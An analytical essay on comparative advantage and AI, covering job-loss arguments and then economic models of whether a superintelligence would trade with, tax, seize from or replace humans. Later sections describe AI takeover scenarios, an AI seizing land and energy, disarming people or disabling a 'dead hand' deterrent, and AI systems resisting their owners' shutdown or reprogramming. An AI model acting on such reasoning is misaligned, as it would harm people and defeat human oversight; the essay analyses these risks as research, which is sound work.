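In his February 2026 essay *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*, the writer David Oks used comparative advantage to answer fears of mass unemployment. Daigle quotes its central passage in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*. Oks argues that what matters is whether people and AI together produce more than AI could alone, not whether AI can do the tasks that people do. He says they clearly do in software, partly because somebody has to tell the AI what the customer wants. He expects demand for labour to hold up if workers become more productive and customers buy much more as prices fall.

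He also argues that technology replaces people more slowly than its abilities suggest, because organisations are full of bottlenecks. An office with a very capable AI system may still have to wait for a signature. This is probably his best short-run argument. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* criticises his case but calls this argument strong for 2026 to 2029. It expects the argument to weaken after that, because new firms built around AI won't have the old firms' bottlenecks and can take their customers.

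Oks's test for whether people still have a place in production is very easy to pass. If AI alone can bake 1,000,000 loaves and AI with a human helper can bake 1,000,001, the helper has a place. But in a competitive market, the helper's pay can't be more than one loaf. An office that cuts its clerks from 100 to 10 can also pass, as long as those 10 add something, but the test doesn't show whether the other 90 will find other work. The critic likewise objects that comparative advantage leaves out wages, the number of jobs and how people divide the gains.

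Demand has to grow a great deal to make up for this. If AI lets each video editor do ten times as much work, the number of editors falls unless people buy ten times as much editing. If they buy only five times as much, half the editors have to find other work, like Ricardo's stocking makers. Oks thinks demand for software is especially likely to grow enough. The critic agrees about software but doubts that demand for tax returns or legal document review will.

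Oks responds to the remaining worry by arguing from history that people have always used new wealth to invent new jobs. The critic agrees about the past but points out that people who lost work on farms and in factories eventually moved into jobs that relied more on thinking, which AI is now learning to do. This weakens the historical argument but doesn't refute it, because people might still pay each other for company, care or entertainment.

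The early evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The critic cites a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of millions of payroll records, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to other workers. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The critic admits that other economic changes may explain some of this. Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026, and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their model predicts this result if firms adopt AI gradually, but they acknowledge that the figures would look the same if AI had not affected employment.

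## Compare trade with seizing the inputs or doing without the weaker party

In the cases so far, the stronger party has paid for the bread, labour or land it got from the weaker one. But it may be able to take these things without paying, or to clear the weaker party off its land. Ricardo compared trade only with autarky, so his result can't show that the stronger party will prefer trade to force.

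### Hot dogs and sunlight

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is answering people who expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

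Perhaps humanity could buy its sunlight instead. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem people cite for this and gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes them all itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

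But suppose Freedonia could take the 15 hot dogs and give nothing in return. It would work only 17 hours, 8 on its own buns and 9 on the other 15 hot dogs. Theft saves Freedonia nine hours, compared with one hour from trade, so theft is the better choice unless it takes more than eight hours of work.

A party that steals Sylvania's hot dogs still needs Sylvania to make them. Yudkowsky mainly argues that the stronger party may not need the weaker party to produce anything, because the weaker party's labour may be worth less than the land or sunlight it occupies. The theorem does not imply that Europeans would have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. Humanity could keep its sunlight through trade only if a superintelligence wanted something that people make and could not get the same thing with fewer resources by using the sunlight itself.

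Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but this doesn't establish that a superintelligence would take the sunlight. That depends on how much it wants more energy and what it would have to give up to take it. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep training AI systems to try harder, because such systems solve harder problems and earn more money, and that some system will eventually have a goal it can always serve a little better with more energy. He also calculates that at 100 watts each, all the human bodies on Earth run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the planet. A superintelligence that cared about people could easily spare the energy to keep them alive, but he claims that trade won't keep them alive if it doesn't care.

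### An acre taken, rented or left alone

In the acre example, one more acre gives the stronger party five more loaves after its other costs, and gives the weaker party one. Suppose the weaker party can also weave, and each hour of its work takes up an acre whichever good it makes, so its 100 hours occupy 100 acres. At any single price, the stronger party then gains at most 25 loaves by trading cloth for the weaker party's bread, or a quarter of a loaf per acre.

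Let *c* be the cost, in loaves, of seizing an acre and holding it for a season, including fighting, guards and damage.

| What the stronger party does | Its gain per acre | What the owner of 100 acres has |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 50 loaves, 50 yards |
| Trades cloth for bread on its best terms | 0.25 of a loaf | 50 loaves, 50 yards |
| Rents the land for 3 loaves an acre | 2 loaves | 300 loaves |
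| Seizes the land | 5 − *c* loaves | Nothing |

Seizure is more profitable than trading goods if 5 − *c* is more than 0.25, which means *c* must be below 4.75. It is more profitable than renting if *c* is below the rent.

Trade in goods does badly here because it leaves the land with someone who gets only a fifth as much from it. Renting does better because it puts the land to the same use as seizure would. At a rent of three loaves an acre, the stronger party prefers a lease to a war that costs more than that. A higher rent makes the owner richer but also makes seizure more attractive. If competition among several stronger parties pushes the rent up to nearly five loaves, each of them would rather seize the land at any cost below that.

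Conquest often has a one-time cost that the conqueror can spread over many harvests. If a season is a year and the interest rate is 5%, a war that costs 60 loaves an acre is equivalent to paying three loaves an acre every year forever. So *c* may be much lower than the initial cost of the fighting suggests if the conqueror expects to hold the land for a long time.

The stronger party may not have to seize the land. If both sides know that *c* is 0.4 of a loaf, it can offer that much as rent, and the owner is better off accepting than losing the land for nothing. She then gets 40 loaves for land that used to yield her 100. Unless she finds other work, she is worse off under this lease, which she signed without a fight, than if the stronger party had never arrived.

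### Exchange without secure property

Trade theory assumes that property is secure, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* reviews research on conflict, which typically arises where property rights are unclear or poorly enforced. Some results in this field are less bleak than the table might suggest.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas 1992) models two sides that each divide their effort between producing things and coercing the other. They can cooperate even if they meet only once, though one side may still dominate the other. Other things being equal, a side whose resources are worth more in production has less power.

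Opportunity cost may be one reason that could happen. For each hour of fighting, the stronger party gives up 1,000 loaves and the weaker party gives up only one. The weaker party therefore has a comparative advantage in fighting, unless the stronger party's lead in fighting is at least as large as its lead in baking.

Suppose that an hour of the stronger party's fighting overcomes *k* hours of defence, and that the weaker party spends all of its 100 hours defending its 100 acres. The stronger party then has to fight for 100/*k* hours, which costs 1,000/*k* loaves an acre. If *k* is 100, an acre costs 10 loaves to seize and isn't worth the trouble. If *k* is 1,000, it costs one loaf, and seizure is more profitable than either trading goods or paying a rent of three loaves. For that rent, the turning point is a *k* of about 333. (The weaker party couldn't keep up such a defence for long, because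 it would have no time left to bake.)

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, go to the opposite extreme and assume that force uses up no resources. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has. In the standard case, the strongest person gets what he likes best, the next strongest gets the best of what remains, and so on. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this outcome is efficient, meaning that no other division would benefit one person without harming another. Economists prove the same thing about competitive markets.

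In one of their examples, several merchants want houses, and each can live in only one. The merchant with the most gold gets his first choice if they buy the houses, and the strongest merchant gets his if they take them by force. Both outcomes are efficient, so we can't infer from efficiency that the weaker party has done well.

In this jungle, the weak have something to live on only because the strong can't use everything. If the strongest person has a use for 70 of 100 acres, the others share the remaining 30, but they get nothing if he has a use for all 100. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without a limit on consumption, the strongest would take everything. They defend the limit by arguing that a person can physically consume only so much. That is reasonable for people, but it may not apply to an AI with an open-ended goal of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

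Piccione adds that the result becomes less reliable once people have to produce the goods. A strong party might use up inputs that a weaker one needs, even though other inputs would have worked just as well. For example, it might build a factory on the only fertile acres when it could have built on rock. This would hurt the weaker party without benefiting the stronger one.

### A ruler that wants people to keep working

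A thief who takes everything this year may find little to take next year, even if using force requires no resources. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses this idea to argue that a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare might still hold back from taking everything. In his example, the superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then weakens the owners' position step by step.

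At first, people can punish theft. If they would lose less by punishing the superintelligence than by letting it steal, it buys its zinc. If they would lose more, it can see that they won't punish it, so it steals.

A superintelligence might be too powerful to punish but still have rivals, and people might be able to move part of their production to a rival's territory. If it takes everything, they move what they can, and it collects much less from then on. A superintelligence that cares enough about its future income therefore takes only part of what they make.

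Then people lose the option of leaving. The superintelligence still has a reason for restraint, because people who expect to lose everything won't produce much. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year if it carries on that way, and *T* what it could get every year from a tax. If it values a loaf next year at *δ* of a loaf today, it prefers the tax when

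*δ (S − s) ≥ S − T*

Suppose people grow 100 loaves a year and need 60 to live. A tax can take 40 loaves every year. Taking everything yields 100 loaves in the first year but perhaps only 10 a year afterwards, because people plant little. The superintelligence prefers the tax if it values a loaf next year at least two-thirds as much as a loaf today. Thompson expects it to be at least that patient, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

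In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by making just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If it wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on how people in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't effectively punish the superintelligence or escape it, and that the superintelligence is short-sighted. The argument deserves weight because it doesn't rely on kindness, but it contradicts the claim that the stronger party will prefer trade. Once people can't punish the superintelligence, it buys from them only when it has no later chance to collect. If it can come back every year, it takes part of their output and gives nothing in return. Thompson applies the same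 reasoning to slavery, and expects a patient owner to provide food, health care and education if these make the slaves more productive.

Thompson's superintelligence can trade with people, steal from them, tax them or leave them alone, but it can't remove them and use their land itself. He uses comparative advantage to explain why it would want human output. Its processing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering than in zinc production, so it leaves the zinc to people. This assumes that the inputs people occupy have no better use, which Yudkowsky disputes.

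Allowing replacement changes most of the results. In the acre example, someone who grows one loaf on an acre and needs 0.6 of it to live can pay a tax of at most 0.4. The stronger party could get five loaves by using the acre directly, 4.6 more than the tax. Suppose that clearing the grower off the acre costs 20 loaves once. The extra 4.6 loaves a year are worth 4.6/(1 − *δ*) in total, which is more than 20 if *δ* is above 0.77. A ruler more patient than that would remove the taxpayers rather than tax them, whereas in Thompson's model patience protects people.

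Threatening to leave stops working too, because people who flee can't take their acres with them. Producing only enough to live on doesn't help either, because the acre is worth five loaves to the stronger party however hard its farmer works. Punishment still helps, because it makes seizure less attractive.

Thompson warns that if designers give AI systems short-term goals to make them safer, a powerful system might grab resources in more harmful ways. That follows if the system seeks what people produce, but if it seeks the land they occupy, short-term goals could make it safer, because it would have less reason to give up resources now for land that yields returns later.

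He briefly considers a superintelligence that needs no human inputs but harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the more harm it did, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But if it needs nothing from people, it may not want anything they can offer.

### Peaceful bargains that leave people worse off

The landowner who accepts 0.4 of a loaf an acre is better off than if she had refused, but worse off than before the stronger party arrived. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a model of humans and AI around that difference. A party's disagreement point is what it ends up with if there is no deal, and a bargain guarantees it no more than that. If one side can harm the other when talks fail, the other's disagreement point may be well below what it had before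 the two met.

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. How well off people are depends on their share *x* and on *s*, the productivity of resources in human hands, which AI raises:

*u = 1 − e^(−sx)*

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so *u* was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, people can reach the same *u* with a fifth of the resources. In general, they need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before.

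An AI that doesn't care about people will give up that fifth only if it gets more in return. Let *θ* be the fraction of its normal productivity that the AI keeps if it has no human help. If it gives people a fifth of the resources, it has four-fifths left and uses them at full productivity. If it gives them nothing, it has everything but produces only *θ* times as much with it. It gains from the deal only if *θ* is below 0.8. For any *s*, both sides can gain without the AI caring about people if

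*θ < 1 − 1/s*

This assumes that a share of 1/*s* is also enough to keep people working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. If that takes a larger share, the larger share replaces 1/*s* in the condition.

At a *θ* of 0.7, the AI would give up as much as 30% of the resources for human help, so any share between 20% and 30% makes both sides better off. At 0.9, it would give up at most 10%. People would then be at about 0.39 instead of 0.63, or 38% worse off by this measure. They would still be useful to the AI and might still have a comparative advantage in something, but their help would be worth less than the resources they need, like the work of the horse that cost more to keep than it earned.

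The condition depends on whether the AI learns to do without people, not on its overall capability. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with human help and without it, so that help is still worth the same fraction of its output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will learn to do without people as it improves.

Meeting the condition means only that a good deal is possible. Suppose the AI can produce nothing without people, but people would lose half their original welfare if talks broke down. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it offers them about 8% of the resources, which leaves them with half their original welfare, and they accept. This extreme case isn't entirely convincing, because an AI that depended completely on people would lose everything by carrying out its threat. Less extreme versions are more plausible. Mohseni solved the model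 for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that benefited both sides without any care was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Mohseni also shows that people who compete to supply the AI can lose even if it needs what they supply. If several identical groups offer the same input, the AI buys from whichever asks least, and each group ends up with its disagreement point. In one of his calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI must already care about them a great deal when it is only half independent. This gap comes from assuming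 that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

The model sets a demanding standard, since people have to be at least as well off as when they owned everything. They could fall short of it without starving. The required share of resources also shrinks as people become more productive. If *s* is 50 instead of 5, they need only 2% of the resources, and both sides can gain until the AI can produce 98% as much without them. This is the best reason to hope that exchange could keep people well off for a long time, even with an AI that hardly needs them. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far.

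### How expensive conflict would be

If force is expensive enough, the stronger party will pay for what it wants. In Mohseni's model, people can make up for not being needed if they can do enough damage. Let *γ* be the output that the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. For a deal that leaves people at least as well off as before, *γ* and the value of their help together have to exceed the share they need:

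*(1 − θ) + γ > 1/s*

With an *s* of 5 and a *θ* of 0.9, human help is worth 0.1 and people need 0.2. If people could also destroy 15% of the AI's potential output, their help and the avoided damage would together be worth 0.25, and the AI would do better to give them the 0.2 than to fight. But if the AI then became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage, *γ* would fall to 0.015 and the deal would no longer be worth it. People would stay safe only if their ability to do damage grew along with the AI's productivity. An AI that kept the peace only for this reason would also be better off if people didn't exist, so it would have a motive to disarm them.

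Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could also make victory less valuable. They mention a "dead hand" system, which, if an AI took over, would automatically destroy resources it wanted. If such a system halved the value of each acre, seizure would bring the stronger party 2.5 − *c* loaves instead of 5 − *c*. It would then prefer to pay a rent of three loaves unless *c* was below 0.5. This works only if the stronger party believes in the system and can't disable it first.

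Seizure can also frighten off other trading partners. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Many were rich merchants whose families had converted from Judaism. Foreigners couldn't recover loans to a merchant once the Inquisition had imprisoned him, so they became wary of dealing with the Portuguese at all. The country lost a great deal of trade, but the Inquisition kept the assets and carried on. Large total losses from seizure offer little protection if whoever decides to seize the property doesn't bear most of them.

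There is better evidence that trade itself makes conflict less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial in Israel, people who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Salib and Goldstein use this research to support their case for trade with AI.

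The trial is the most convincing evidence because it assigned people at random, whereas cities and countries that trade more may be more peaceful for other reasons. But all of this research is about conflicts between people, in which neither side was a thousand times as productive as the other or could have replaced the other's workers with machines. The findings fit the upper half of the range for *c*, where both sides can do each other serious harm, better than the lower half.

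### Law and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein consider what both sides would lose by fighting, but they also argue that current law pushes them towards it. AI systems are property, and their owners have good reason to switch off or reprogram any system whose goals differ from theirs. A capable system would therefore have good reason to resist. The threat of legal penalties would deter it very little, because it already expects to lose everything.

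A promise not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a serious breach. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. If AI systems had the right to make them, each side could gain a little from every deal and would have something to lose by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a game. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each round of trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 rounds, each has earned more than it could have gained by attacking. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. But long-term trade is now also an equilibrium, and a much more profitable one.

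The game leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones. More rounds can't always make up for it, although Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just require more of them. If each round is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one round a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's or more, which seems possible. With one round a year, the interest rate would have to be below about 0.06%.

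A bigger problem is that an attack in this game brings a gain only once, while trade brings gains forever. Seized land would also keep bringing gains. Each season in the acre example, the stronger party gains at most a quarter of a loaf an acre from trading goods, and 5 − *c* from seizing the land. More seasons multiply both gains equally, so the larger one stays larger. Repeated trade discourages a party from robbing a partner whose future work it wants, but not from taking land or energy that it could use better itself.

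Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. Their argument, like Noah Smith's, works if AI is short of computer chips but not if it is short of energy, which people need too. An AI short of energy, they write, would take over the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They would also not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, because sudden growth in AI power could make attack more attractive than trade.

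Such growth is a problem for any long-term agreement, because a party that is becoming stronger can promise to keep today's terms and later break that promise. In Mohseni's model, people who foresee this may stop AI development while they still can, even when both sides would gain from continuing on fair terms. A binding commitment would avoid that loss, and it would be easiest to obtain early, while people still have bargaining power. It would also have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforces it.

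The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on the income from what they own as long as humans and AI systems accept the same laws. Many rich but physically weak people live this way now, because the police and courts protect their property. Mohseni objects that once people have no leverage, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself could enforce those laws. People's safety would then depend on the enforcing AI's goals or on whether the constraint holds.

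AI systems might still enforce the law on each other, and Mohseni's model also shows how strong that enforcement must be. Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, law-abiding systems leave a fifth of their resources to people, and offenders leave nothing. The law-abiding systems fall behind unless offenders expect to lose at least a fifth of their resources in penalties. If monitors confiscate half of an offender's resources, they need to catch at least two offenders in five. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, enforcement weakens as offenders become more common, and past a certain point the offenders take over.

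### An AI that doesn't need people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use an evolutionary model to study how far AI's dependence on people keeps people safe. AI systems that share software and computers can all fail at once, and may then need people to restore them. If people restore mainly the systems that have helped them, helpful systems can spread, even though helping takes resources they could have used to copy themselves.

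This protection disappears if people can't tell well enough which systems have helped them, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. Lo and Zhao also find that the help that survives may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking. But under the model's assumptions, AI can't drive people to extinction as long as it can't recover without them. With fewer people, AI gets less help after each failure, so its population shrinks and does less harm.

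Barnett, who forecast wages below subsistence, has argued that an AI that doesn't need people could also be less dangerous, because it has less reason to harm them. It would have no motive to enslave them, for instance, whereas Thompson's superintelligence enslaves people because it wants what they make. Satisfying people who want only material goods would also take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little to gain by depriving them.

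Mohseni agrees that if AI can get everything it wants without taking anything that people have, people lose nothing when it stops dealing with them, and they return to living as they did before. But an AI with no use for human labour could still want more land and energy than it has, and if it could outbid people for them, it wouldn't have to start a war to get them.

In the acre example, the owner's safety then depends on how quickly extra land loses its value to the stronger party, as the landless tenant's did. If seizing an acre costs one loaf and trading goods with its owner is worth a quarter of a loaf, the stronger party stops seizing land when the next acre would add less than 1.25 loaves. If it has no use for the owner's goods, it stops when the next acre would add less than one loaf. Its need for those goods therefore protects only the owners of acres that would add between 1 and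 1.25 loaves.
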